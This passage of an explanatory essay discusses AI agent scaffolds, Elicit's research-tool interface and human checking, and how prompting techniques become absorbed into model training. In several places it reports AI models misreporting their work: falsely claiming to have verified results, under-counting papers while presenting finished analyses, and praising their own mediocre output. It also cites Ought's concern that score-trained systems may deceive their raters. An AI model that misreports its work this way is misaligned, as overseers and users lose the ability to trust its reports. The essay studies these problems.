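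*Beyond the Model* (2026) also found that sophisticated scaffolds usually helped weaker models more than stronger ones, but not the weakest models. A model must be able to use a complicated scaffold's tools and follow its instructions to benefit from it. Similarly, in the retriever experiments, GPT-4.1 gained more from better search results than the stronger GPT-5 or the weaker Qwen3-32B, which rarely searched.

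Li, Zhou and colleagues ran the same five models on easier and harder tasks, so their results allow another test. The table shows each model's average score across the four scaffolds that all the models used, and the gap in points between its best and worst scaffold.

| Model | General terminal tasks: average | Gap | Hard command-line tasks: average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64% | 5 | 54% | 11 |
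| Claude Opus 5 | 62% | 7 | 41% | 27 |
| GLM-5.3 | 59% | 9 | 39% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 14 | 17% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57% | 11 | 7% | 6 |

On the general tasks, the two strongest models depended least on the scaffold, as expected. This pattern did not hold on the hard tasks, where DeepSeek V4 Pro failed almost everything regardless of the scaffold, and Claude Opus 5, the second-best model, depended on it by far the most. Scaffolds seem to matter most when a task is just within a model's reach. A stronger model needs less help with today's tasks, but people will then give it harder ones.

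*PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks in several languages, provides the clearest counterexample to the simple claim. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 92.3% of tasks in Claude Code but only 69.8% in Codex, the scaffold that OpenAI makes for its own models. GLM-5.1 had a much lower best score, but it completed between 78% and 79% of tasks in all four scaffolds, so it beat Claude Opus 4.8 in Codex. A strong model's general ability doesn't always make up for using a scaffold designed for a different model.

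### How large the gains are and how long they last

Replacing a competent scaffold with a better one usually adds a few points, and sometimes more than ten on hard tasks. Fixing a bad match between model and scaffold can add over 20. These gains confirm the parts claim for scaffolds, since the weights stay the same. They are comparable to the gain from a new generation of models but less predictable, because the best scaffold changes with the model and the task. In Li, Zhou and colleagues' study, the best scaffold for four of the five models depended on the benchmark.

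A scaffold can also be very specialised. Li, Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 improve the scaffold of another model, LongCat-2.0, over four rounds, using three tasks that involved making software run faster. The new scaffold included instructions to find out what the test rewarded, save the best result, and try a bigger change when progress stalled. It raised LongCat's average by 12 points on those three tasks and by 6 on similar ones. GPT-5.5 gained 3 points from the same scaffold. There was no clear gain on other kinds of AI development. This is close to what defenders of separability want, which is a large benefit on chosen tasks with little effect elsewhere. However, the instructions sound general enough to help with almost any task.

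Zhang and colleagues doubt that better models will make scaffolds unnecessary. They point out that Anthropic has redesigned parts of Claude Code as its models improved, rather than just removing them. However, removing parts of a scaffold does sometimes help. In one case they collected, an agent built by the software company Vercel went from completing 80% of a set of tasks to all of them when Vercel cut its tools from 15 to 2.

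The most durable parts of a scaffold are probably those that give a model something it can't supply for itself. Even a very capable model can't respond to an error message it never receives or continue after the software has ended its run. In 100 runs, openJiuwen prompted a model to continue from its partial reasoning after a length limit cut off its output, and 48 of those runs went on to earn at least some credit. Instructions on how to work are easier for a better model to do without. openJiuwen's reminder to re-check everything led to extra testing but didn't change the result in any of the paired runs that Li, Zhou and colleagues read closely.

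Specialised research workflows consist largely of such instructions, so their advantage is likely to be temporary unless someone keeps rebuilding them. They still have some value to people who want research help before general models improve further. Asta v0 led the plain loop for eight months at most, but during that time it was the best research agent on the benchmark, even though it was built on older models.

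## Interfaces and human checking: the case of Elicit

The agents in those scaffold experiments worked alone, and an automatic test graded their output. With a research tool, a person usually reads the output, corrects it and decides how far to trust it. A better interface can make that person faster and more accurate without changing the model's output.

### What an interface can add

Suppose the doctor who asked for a table of iron trials gets 40 trials with five facts about each, or 200 cells. The model has filled in 20 of the cells wrongly. The doctor has two hours for checking and notices 90% of the errors in the cells they check. (These numbers are invented.) If the doctor has to open each paper and look for the figure, each cell takes five minutes, so they can check 24 cells and catch about 2 of the 20 errors. If clicking on a cell opens the paper at the right sentence, each cell takes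 30 seconds, so they can check the whole table and catch about 18.

In general, the number of errors left in the table is

N × e × (1 − s × d)

N is the number of cells, e is the model's error rate, s is the share of cells the person checks, and d is the share of errors they notice in those cells. A better model lowers e, while a better interface raises s or d. In the example, the better interface leaves 2 errors. Without any checking, a model would need an error rate of 1% to do as well.

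Sentence-level citations, which link each claim to the passage behind it, mainly raise s. *Barriers and facilitators to initiating and adhering to harm reduction services*, a published systematic review, used Elicit in this way. Elicit showed where in each article it had found its answer, and one of three reviewers checked every extraction. An evidence table, with a row for each study and a column for each fact, raises d, because a dose a thousand times larger than the others in its column is easy to notice.

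Visible steps can help researchers find errors that they would miss by checking individual table cells. A researcher who can see how many papers each filter removed might notice that the filter for randomised trials discarded the best evidence on caffeine. If the tool makes correction easy, they can change that filter and rerun the later steps without starting again.

An interface can also help with decisions. R&D World's *Elsevier expands LeapSpace with writing coach and Claim Radar* (2026) describes a tool that splits a researcher's draft into separate claims, labels each one supported, mixed or contradicted, and counts the references on each side. The researcher still has to decide whether the contradicting papers are any good. However, a model has to produce the labels, so the help doesn't come from the interface alone.

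### Ought's argument for supervising process

Elicit's design came out of an argument about how to train AI. In 2022, Ought placed machine-learning systems on a spectrum from outcome-based systems, which developers optimise for the quality of the final results, to process-based systems, in which people break a task into steps they understand and supervise each one. Ought's example of trust in a process was the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan, although nobody had launched many similar telescopes before.

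A developer could use either approach to train an AI adviser for business decisions. Training on the returns from past decisions would teach it to choose whatever looks good in hindsight. Alternatively, it could learn to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor who has examined them thoroughly with AI tools.

Ought gave two reasons for preferring process, and called the first "differential capabilities". Grading a thirty-year forecast by its outcome takes thirty years, but if people can break the forecast into short subtasks, they can demonstrate or grade each one now. Ought wanted AI to become more helpful for qualitative research, long-term forecasting and planning than for persuasion or military robotics, but it didn't propose holding back general capability.

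The second reason was safety. A system that learns only from a score may raise it in ways its developers didn't want, such as deceiving the people who assign it. If each component has a role that people understand, the system has fewer opportunities to do this.

Ought admitted that process-based systems might lose to systems trained end to end. A developer can almost always improve performance on a single measure by adjusting all the components together, but the components then stop having separate meanings. End-to-end training had already replaced more structured systems in image recognition and language processing. Ought hoped to have process-based systems ready for high-stakes uses by the time advanced AI caused trouble.

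Ivan Vendrov, commenting on Ought's essay, doubted that process-based systems would stay easier to understand as they grew. He thought he could probably predict the behaviour and failures of a system better if he knew which outcome it had been optimised for, and in what environment, than if it were an equally good program with thousands of lines of human-written code. People might therefore do better to spend their limited time specifying the outcome. He also expected anyone maintaining a process-based system to face strong pressure to train it end to end.

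Vendrov did see an economic reason for modular systems to survive. The maker of a robotic arm could combine a general vision network with a general action network, and the cost of training both could be spread across many other products. The parts would stay separate, but the maker would depend on general-purpose models.

### Ten subtasks and the limits of GPT-3

Elicit's first literature workflow was small enough that most of Vendrov's objection did not apply to it. According to Ought, it joined about ten subtasks. One ranked papers by how likely they were to answer the user's question, and another used each abstract to answer the question in one sentence. Others predicted whether the abstract's answer was yes or no, identified randomised trials, extracted details such as sample size and location, and searched later papers for criticism of a study's methods. Engineers specified only the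 dependencies between subtasks, and the software ran as many as possible in parallel. Most subtasks produced a sentence or a number that a reader could compare with the abstract.

Readers needed to check Elicit's one-sentence answers because GPT-3, which wrote them, sometimes invented claims. It did so even though it had the entire abstract in its input and could have copied out the most relevant sentence word for word. Ought described the model as "capable but unaligned", meaning that it could do the task but often didn't. Better retrieval would not have prevented these errors, because the relevant text was already in the input.

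Even after Ought fine-tuned the model, about 10% of its answers misrepresented the abstract. If the errors are independent, a page of ten answers has a 65% chance of containing at least one misrepresentation (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so a reader who wanted to rely on the page had to check all ten.

When a subtask failed, Ought asked whether the cause was a shortage of good data or the limits of the model. It was confident that models would improve, so it worked mainly on the data and the training objectives. Ought therefore planned to rely on other companies for general progress and to direct that progress towards good reasoning, and it never expected to get excellent research assistance from a fixed model.

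### From a ten-step workflow to a research agent

Elicit grew from about 1,500 monthly users in the spring of 2022 to more than 200,000 by September 2023, when it also had $9 million in new funding. That month, Ought (2023) announced that it had turned Elicit into a separate public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Ought sold its intellectual property to the new company and transferred most of its staff there so that Elicit could raise money and grow. Ought kept a stake in the company and expected to do very little for several years.

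Elicit now searches 138 million papers and 545,000 clinical trials, and can analyse up to 20,000 data points at once. It cites sources for its claims sentence by sentence. Its newest product is a research agent that also works with public data and the user's own documents, and produces reports, tables and calculations. Seven of the 20 largest life-science companies use Elicit for work ranging from ranking possible drug targets to defending a drug's price.

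In *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Elicit's founders Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun explained how much of the 2022 argument they still accept. In an informal test, Stuhlmüller told several AI agents to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When he asked how many they had analysed, general-purpose models reported fewer than 100. He blames training that rewards convincing results, since a reader who saw only the finished analysis would not have noticed the omission. One founder's anecdote about rival products is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the scaffold experiments, in which the models falsely reported having verified their work.

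Elicit addresses this by having its agent write a short program in a language the company designed. The program might tell the tool to screen every paper on a list and then extract data from those that pass. Ordinary software runs the program, so paper 9,999 goes through the same steps as paper 5. This guarantees that each step happens, but the language model can still misread a paper at any step. The model has more flexibility than it did in 2022, because it now chooses the steps that Ought's engineers used to write.

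The founders' experience also partly supports Vendrov. Around 2021, Ought built the Interactive Composition Explorer, a program that displayed every step in a chain of calls to language models. Byun said that reading the steps in order was a slow way to find mistakes and didn't scale. She prefers checks that are independent of the original reasoning, such as testing whether the conclusions contradict each other or how much they change when an input changes. Stuhlmüller added that a record of the tool's actions can be more useful than the model's written thoughts. For example, the record shows when a model has commented on a paper's conclusions without opening its methods section.

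Elicit still fine-tunes models a little, mainly to make them cheaper to run at scale. It gets new abilities from other companies' models, as Ought expected. In December 2025, for example, Elicit reported that Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.5 was better at extracting data and writing reports than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and models from Google and OpenAI. Elicit can therefore improve when Anthropic trains a better general model, and users may find it hard to tell this apart from an improvement in Elicit's own design.

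Independent tests of Elicit have been less favourable than the company's descriptions. *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues) compared Elicit's extractions from randomised trials with a person's. Elicit extracted the same information in 20.7% of cases and more in 29.3%, but in the other half its extractions matched only partly or deviated. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder) used Elicit to repeat the searches for four reviews. Its results contained a smaller share of irrelevant papers than the original searches did and included some studies those searches had missed, but it missed too many others to replace a standard search. Elicit changes often, so these results may not apply to later versions.

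### What happens when people check the output

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared data extraction by a version of Claude, with a person verifying the results, to extraction done entirely by people. It used six systematic reviews that were already under way, covering 63 studies and 9,341 items of data. The people who judged disagreements didn't know which method had produced which answer.

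| | Claude, checked by a person | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| Items with errors | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Items with major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Share of the available data that they recorded | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Share of the recorded data that was right | 99.2% | 98.9% |

The AI-assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although Gartlehner and colleagues had trouble tracking time consistently. It was also slightly more accurate. The last two rows show that the data people recorded were almost always correct under either method, and that most errors were omissions.

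Showing the source passage beside each claim helps a person catch invented claims but not omissions. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* examined 164 errors by an OpenAI model and found that 83 were omissions and only 14 were invented data. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) also found that models' main weakness in data extraction was leaving out key information. Customised prompts raised the share of information the models found by up to 15%. An interface could help people catch omissions by marking the sections of a paper that the model never opened, or by highlighting numbers that appear in the paper but not in the table.

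A smaller trial found a less certain benefit. In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026) asked five experienced reviewers in Japan to summarise papers on mpox, assess them and propose clinical actions. For each paper, the reviewer was randomly assigned to work with or without a summary by OpenAI's o3. Over 20 tasks, reviewers took an average of 27.5 minutes with the summary and 34.5 without. After adjustment for differences between reviewers and papers, the saving was 7.9 minutes. The margin of error runs from 17.3 minutes saved to 1.5 minutes lost, so the summaries may not have saved any time.

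All the reviewers' summaries were accurate with and without AI, so the trial couldn't show whether AI affected accuracy. The AI wrote only the summary, and it received only the first 10,000 characters of each paper, which is probably less than half of an average paper in the trial.

In *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review*, Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues (2025) studied a whole rapid review rather than one stage. One researcher used AI tools, including Elicit and ChatGPT, and another reviewed the same topic without them. According to PublicTechnology's *Government reveals AI vs human tests for policy reports* (2025), the AI-assisted review took 90.5 hours, 23% less than the 117.75 hours for the other. Analysis took 15 hours with AI and 34 without, but some other stages were faster without AI, and the first AI-assisted draft needed more revision. Because only one researcher did each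 review, the difference in time could easily come from the researchers rather than the tools.

Larger savings usually come from screening, where the tool sorts papers into likely and unlikely candidates. *How Much Time Does Artificial Intelligence Really Save in Evidence Synthesis?* (2025) found a median saving of 60%, but from only eight measurements. Screening can also shift work to a later stage. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, an AI screener kept 251 records where human screeners kept 89, so someone would have to read the extra records.

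Once AI has done the first draft, checking takes up most of the remaining time. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* reports that a customised ChatGPT extracted the data from a study in 26.6 seconds. With human review, the whole job took just under 14 minutes, 22 minutes less than extraction by people. *Government-built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (Think Digital Partners, 2025) describes a UK government tool that sorts responses to public consultations into themes. The tool took about two hours on one consultation, and experts then spent 22 hours checking its work. An interface that let the experts check twice as fast would have saved 11 of those 24 hours, compared with two for an instant model.

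### No test of the interface alone

These studies compare people who have AI help with people who don't, and none varies the interface while holding the model fixed. The time saved therefore includes the benefit of both the model and the way the tool presents its work.

Some studies change several parts of the display at once. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, clinicians chose papers for a review from 30 candidates. For half their topics, they saw the AI's ranking, its assessment of each criterion and its explanation. This design can't show whether the explanations helped or the ranking alone would have been enough.

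*Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* comes closer to testing presentation, because its participants screened the same number of papers with or without an AI ranking. With the ranking, they found 71.4% more of the relevant papers and took 44.2% less time. But the ranking is itself the model's judgement, and the study had only two participants.

Another problem for studies of Elicit is that researchers can't hold its model fixed. *Effects of Low-Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diets on Anaerobic Performance in Competitive Athletes* is a review that used Elicit in September and October 2025. The platform chose a model for each task, and the reviewers had no control over the choice.

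Ishikane and colleagues' method would suit a proper test of whether linking summaries to their sources helps reviewers catch mistakes. They generated each summary once, before the trial, and stored it. An experimenter could therefore give every reviewer the same summaries, but link each sentence to its source for only half of the reviewers. The experimenter could also plant errors in some of the summaries and compare how many each group caught.

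Until someone runs such an experiment, the case for interfaces rests mostly on calculations about the work of checking. A small study described in the AI Search Evidence Wiki, a collection of findings on academic search tools, offers some indirect support. Researchers in the study verified sources themselves when an AI tool didn't make clear where its claims came from. A clearer interface would presumably have saved them some of that work.

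### Whether reliable models make checking unnecessary

A human check adds less when models make fewer errors. If the error rate in the doctor's table fell from 10% to 1%, two hours of checking with the better interface would catch about 2 errors instead of 18. Models are becoming more reliable. Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos invented much less than Opus 4.6, which already invented little.

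People also check imperfectly. In Gartlehner and colleagues' study, 9% of the items still contained errors after a person had verified them. On Consult's task, two human teams agreed with each other only 55% of the time, while the tool agreed with human analysts 83% of the time. A second model might soon check the first one better than a tired reviewer can. Elicit is preparing for this with a plan, described in its update, to make tasks easier for both the model and the user to verify.

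Defenders of human checking reply that unverified output is of limited use in research, even when it is nearly always right. The doctor may know that 1% of cells are wrong on average, but not which 2 of the 200 they are, and one wrong dose could change the treatment. A company that wants a regulator to accept its drug must show evidence for each claim. Systematic reviewers hold each other to the same standard, even though each of them is competent. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* explains that at least two people normally extract the same data and then reconcile their answers.

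The errors that remain may also be harder to see. Elicit's update lists calibration and telling correlation from causation among Mythos's weaknesses. A citation can be accurate while the conclusion drawn from it is wrong. Stuhlmüller adds that users can still sway models too easily. A model might give a clinical trial a 30% chance of failing, then change its estimate as soon as the user mentions how often trials fail in general. An interface that makes correction easy can worsen the problem, because the model may accept a mistaken correction as readily as a good one.

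This reply shows that the work has to be checked, but not that a person has to check it. For extracting doses and sample sizes, a second model and a few human spot checks will probably be enough before long, and a good interface will become less valuable for that work. Its value should last longer for questions whose answers don't contain their own evidence. Stuhlmüller's example is whether any paper refutes a claim. A thorough search and a cursory one can both return "no", and a researcher can tell them apart only by looking at what the tool searched for and read.

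## How prompting and workflow techniques become part of model training

When a scaffold prompts a model to search again or check its citations, it also produces a record of the model doing so. A developer can train on such records, and the next model may then do these things without being told to. This is *absorption*, in which the trained model takes over something that a prompt or scaffold used to supply. The development claim failed this way in the invented example of the medical-review company.

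### Training on successful runs

A developer can bring about absorption in two ways. One starts from runs with the scaffold:

1. Run the model with the scaffold on many tasks.
2. Save a transcript of each run, including the reasoning, the searches and the answer.
3. Throw away the transcripts of runs that failed.
4. Train the model to produce the remaining transcripts from the task alone, without the scaffold's instructions.
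5. Repeat with the improved model.

In the fourth step, the training algorithm adjusts the weights θ to make this sum as large as possible:

Σ R(τ) · log p_θ(τ | x), with each τ drawn from p_old(τ | x, s)

Here x is the task, s is the scaffold's instructions and τ is a transcript. R(τ) is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and p_old is the model that produced the transcripts. The instructions affect which transcripts p_old produces, but the new model gets only x as input, so it learns to act as if it also had s.

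The other way is to reward success directly, using reinforcement learning. The algorithm then maximises the average reward over the model's own runs:

J(θ) = E[R(τ)], with each τ drawn from p_θ(τ | x)

This formula doesn't contain s. Any behaviour that leads to success becomes more likely, whether or not anyone thought of asking for it.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that training a model only on its successful transcripts approximates reinforcement learning. Failed runs have a reward of 0, so they contribute nothing when the reinforcement learning algorithm calculates how to change the weights to raise the expected reward, J.

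Zelikman and colleagues gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, a prompt containing 10 worked examples. The model then wrote out its reasoning for thousands of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, such as where people put their grapes just before paying for them. The researchers kept the reasoning that led to right answers, trained the original model on it, and repeated the process. When the model got a question wrong, they told it the right answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then trained on this reasoning with the hint removed.

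The final model answered 72.5% of the questions correctly. GPT-J scored about 37% with the worked examples in its prompt and 60% after training on the answers without any reasoning. A model 30 times as large scored 73.0%.

To use this method, a developer must be able to tell success from failure. Answer keys make this possible for multiple-choice questions, though a model can still be right for the wrong reasons. Literature reviews don't have answer keys, so a developer needs a substitute, such as the rubrics used to train DR Tulu.

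A scaffold mainly saves training time when the model already shows the desired behaviour sometimes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a scaffold tells a model to reread each source before citing it. The model does this in 80% of runs with the instruction and 5% without it. Its reports succeed in 60% of runs where it rereads and 30% of runs where it doesn't. Out of 100 runs with the scaffold, the developer keeps the 54 successful ones, of which 48, or 89%, include rereading. If the new model copies this mixture, it will reread its sources in 89% of runs even without the instruction.

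Without the scaffold, only 9.5% of the successful runs would include rereading. Each round of training would double the ratio of runs with rereading to runs without it, so the model would need about seven rounds to reach a similar level. But if the model never reread a source by itself, there would be no rereading to reward, and the developer would need the scaffold or another source of examples of rereading.

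### From step-by-step prompts to reasoning models

In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that language models solve more problems if the prompt contains examples with the intermediate steps written out. An example might show that someone who takes two 65-milligram iron tablets a day takes 130 milligrams a day, and therefore 3,900 milligrams in 30 days. The technique became known as *chain-of-thought prompting*.

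*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) then showed that models didn't need the examples. Adding the same sentence, "Let's think step by step", before every answer improved results on arithmetic, logic puzzles and questions about dates. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that this often helped less than a prompt written for the task. They also explain that chain-of-thought prompting originally worked only in large models, but now works in smaller ones, partly because developers train models to reason this way.

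OpenAI's o1, released as a preview in September 2024, was the first widely used *reasoning model*. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI did not publish the details, but a few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published much more about its own reasoning models.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by rewarding success directly. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, DeepSeek gave the model no human-written reasoning to imitate. The reward came from simple rules that checked whether the answer was right, for example by running the model's code, and whether the reasoning was in the required format. The model learned to reason well, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

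To fix this, DeepSeek combined the two methods in R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company collected thousands of starter examples in a conversational style and then used reinforcement learning. Next, DeepSeek had the model produce many answers, kept the best, and trained the model on them along with examples of writing and other tasks. A final round of reinforcement learning aimed to make the model more helpful, less harmful, and better at reasoning.

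Step-by-step prompts add very little to the accuracy of models trained this way. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, asked eight models 198 difficult science questions, 25 times each. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, tested 12 models on 10 sets of multiple-choice questions. The table shows how much a step-by-step prompt changed average accuracy, compared with a prompt that asked only for the answer.

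| Study | Models without built-in reasoning | Models with built-in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Meincke and colleagues | +4.4% to +13.5% | −3.3% to +3.1% |
| Preet and colleagues | +3.9 to +4.7 points | Within 0.5 points of no change |

The first column probably overstates the value of the prompt. Meincke and colleagues found that many models without built-in reasoning wrote out some steps by default, and a prompt for an immediate answer stopped them from doing so. The step-by-step prompt also made the reasoning models take 20–80% longer to answer.

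Reasoning itself is still valuable. When Preet and colleagues switched on GPT-5.4's built-in reasoning, its accuracy rose by 12.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, gained only 2.1 points. A general model can now provide every user with reasoning that used to require a carefully written prompt.

How quickly a prompt loses its value depends on how the developer trained the model. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared older and newer models from three families on 218 programming tasks. Structured prompts helped GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5, and sometimes made GPT-4o's results worse. But the newer Qwen model still benefited a lot from examples, including examples of faulty reasoning. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and none was a reasoning model. OpenAI's models had therefore begun to absorb prompting techniques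 before o1, but newer versions of a model did not always do so.

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) compares step-by-step prompts to the hand-designed features of earlier AI systems, which helped at first but later performed worse than features the systems learned themselves. Its experiments used only school mathematics problems and models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

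Instructions about how much effort to spend can still help. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, describes asking ChatGPT to count references. ChatGPT answered in under 5 seconds and got the number wrong, but in a new conversation it spent about 400 seconds and got it right. The guide recommends telling models to "think hard", although it also cites research in which step-by-step prompts made reasoning models worse at psychology tasks. A model may have learned how to reason without reliably recognising when a task needs more reasoning.

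### Medprompt and o1-preview

Medprompt is a good test of absorption because the same research group measured it before and after reasoning models appeared. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, developed it at Microsoft to see whether GPT-4 could beat models trained specifically for medicine. It has three parts:

- *Similar examples.* For each exam question, software finds the five most similar questions in a training set, by comparing vectors, and puts them in the prompt.
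- *Written-out reasoning.* GPT-4 writes its own reasoning for the training questions in advance. The software keeps only the reasoning that reached the right answer.
- *A vote.* GPT-4 answers the exam question five times, with the answer choices in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

Medprompt and STaR both keep model-generated reasoning only if it reaches the correct answer. STaR fine-tunes the model on this reasoning, while Medprompt uses it as examples in the prompt, so a developer who had run Medprompt would already have most of the material needed for training. GPT-4 scored 86.9% with its own reasoning in the prompt and 83.8% with reasoning written by medical experts, using the same fixed questions and no voting across multiple answers.

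With the complete Medprompt method, GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Med-PaLM 2, which Google had trained for medicine, scored 86.5%. Although Medprompt was developed for medicine, nothing in it is specific to the field. It raised scores by an average of 7.1 points on medical benchmarks compared with a plain prompt, and by 7.3 on eight other sets of questions, including law, accounting, philosophy and electrical engineering. With medicine as the target, the differential ratio is about 1, although two of the eight sets were nursing exams, which are related to medicine.

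A year later, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *From Medprompt to o1*, gave o1-preview the same exams with a plain prompt.

| Benchmark | GPT-4, plain prompt | GPT-4, Medprompt | o1-preview, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exam) | 78.9% | 90.2% | 96.0% |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 69.5% | 79.1% | 83.9% |
| Clinical knowledge | 86.0% | 95.8% | 93.6% |

The plain-prompt scores for GPT-4 come from a slightly older version of the model. o1-preview usually scored higher, but GPT-4 with Medprompt did better on clinical knowledge. Memorisation is unlikely to explain o1-preview's success, because the model also scored 98.2% on a Japanese licensing exam held after its training data ended, compared with 92.7% for GPT-4 with Medprompt.

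Nori and colleagues also tried the parts of Medprompt on o1-preview separately.

| Part of Medprompt | Effect on GPT-4 (MedQA) | Effect on o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Written-out reasoning | +3.4 points | Already built in, and OpenAI advised against asking for it |
| Examples in the prompt | +2.2 points | Worse on average, and clearly worse on MedQA |
| Vote over several runs | +2.2 points | Better on every benchmark |

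The gains for GPT-4 are approximate because they depend on the order in which the researchers added the parts. The vote probably still helped because it compares separate runs, and a model that reasons well can make a different mistake each time. With a five-run vote, o1-preview reached about 96% on MedQA for about $500, while GPT-4o with Medprompt reached about 92% for about $50. A scaffold that the best model no longer needs can therefore still be useful with a cheaper model.

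These results don't isolate the effect of training a model to reason. GPT-4o, which didn't have o1's training in reasoning, scored 84.4% on MedQA with a plain prompt, 5.5 points above the original GPT-4. Perhaps a third of the improvement from GPT-4 to o1-preview would therefore have happened without that training. Nori and colleagues' view that OpenAI had built the principles behind prompting into o1-preview is a reasonable interpretation of the scores, but they couldn't confirm it because they couldn't see the model's reasoning.

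### Web research

Models were trained to do web research before ReAct, the well-known prompting technique, appeared. In December 2021, OpenAI presented WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to use a simple text browser by imitating people as they looked up answers. ReAct, the loop of reasoning and tool calls described earlier, followed in October 2022 and needed only a few examples in the prompt. In the newsletter history *Prompting, Scaffolding, Post-Training*, loafengr regards ReAct as the point where work on reasoning met work on connecting models to outside information. The paper that introduced ReAct also reported training smaller models on 3,000 successful runs of the prompted model, so the technique began to become part of training as soon as it was published.

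Search-R1, which Bowen Jin and colleagues published in March 2025, replaced imitation with direct reward. The model reasons about a question and can write a search query between special markers. Software runs the search, inserts the results, and lets the model continue until it gives an answer. The reward depends on whether the final answer matches the key. Jin and colleagues excluded the retrieved passages from the training calculation, so that the model would learn to search rather than to reproduce the passages. In their formula, each run is drawn from

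p_θ(τ | x, search engine)

Training changes only the model's weights, θ. The model learns when to search, what to search for and when to stop, but the search engine and its documents stay outside the weights. Changing the retriever can therefore still improve or worsen a search-trained model's performance, as happened with DR Tulu.

OpenAI launched Deep Research as a separate mode of ChatGPT in February 2025. It ran on a version of o3 trained with reinforcement learning on tasks that required browsing and reasoning. Less than six months later, in July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a general product that combined these research skills with the ability to operate websites and could also fill in forms and make presentations.

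Current general models do web research without a special research version. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports scores on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, for models that could summarise their earlier work when their context window filled up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however much room it had for summaries. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 84%. The newer models were better at selecting what to keep in their summaries. This fits Ai2's finding that newer models in a plain loop had caught up with its specialised research agent.

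### What developers remove after a new model

AI companies have begun to describe which parts of their scaffolds they no longer need. In a March 2026 post on building software with long-running agents, Anthropic explained that Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work too early when it predicted that it would run out of context space. The company's scaffold therefore periodically started a new agent with a written handover. Opus 4.5 largely avoided finishing early, so Anthropic dropped the restarts. The scaffold had also made the model build one feature at a time. Anthropic removed this rule for Opus 4.6 because it expected the model not to need it, and in a test of the simplified scaffold, the model worked coherently for over two hours.

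Anthropic kept two other parts. One was a separate planning agent, without which Opus 4.6 started building too soon and produced an application with fewer features. The other was an agent that tested the finished work, because models praised their own output even when it was mediocre. It was much easier to make a separate tester sceptical than to make the builder critical of itself. In a program for composing music, the tester found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record.

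However, the tester wasn't always worth using, because with Opus 4.6 the builder could easily handle some tasks that had previously needed checking. Training has therefore only partly absorbed planning and self-checking.

The largest cut, in July, was to the standing instructions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of them for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. One old rule was to write almost no comments in code. The new rule is to match the surrounding code, which requires more judgement. The 80% figure overstates how much the models have absorbed, though, because Anthropic moved some instructions instead of deleting them. Its guidance on checking code, for example, is now in separate files that the model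 opens when needed.

OpenAI gives similar advice to companies that build on its models. Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns that older prompts often describe the process in too much detail, because earlier models needed more help to stay on track. Such prompts can make GPT-5.5's answers mechanical or keep it from finding a better approach. *Using GPT-6* explains that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to divide work among other agents, a job that scaffolds used to do. A few years earlier, developers had to prompt models to check their work at all, but Astra tests its code so thoroughly that the guide offers a prompt to stop it from over-testing small changes.

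Training can also change a model's behavior in ways that require developers to adjust the scaffold. GPT-6 Astra may delegate less than a developer wants, and it tends to stop and ask questions where earlier models made assumptions. Anthropic starts adjusting Claude Code a few weeks before each model release because every model behaves a little differently. Before releasing Opus 4.7, it added an instruction to counter the model's wordiness.

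These statements all come from companies that benefit from presenting their new models as needing less help. But the companies also maintain these scaffolds and would lose customers if they removed something important. Anthropic's first attempt to simplify its software-building scaffold made the results worse. Anthropic had cut too much at once to tell which part had mattered, so it began removing one part at a time.

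### What stays outside the model

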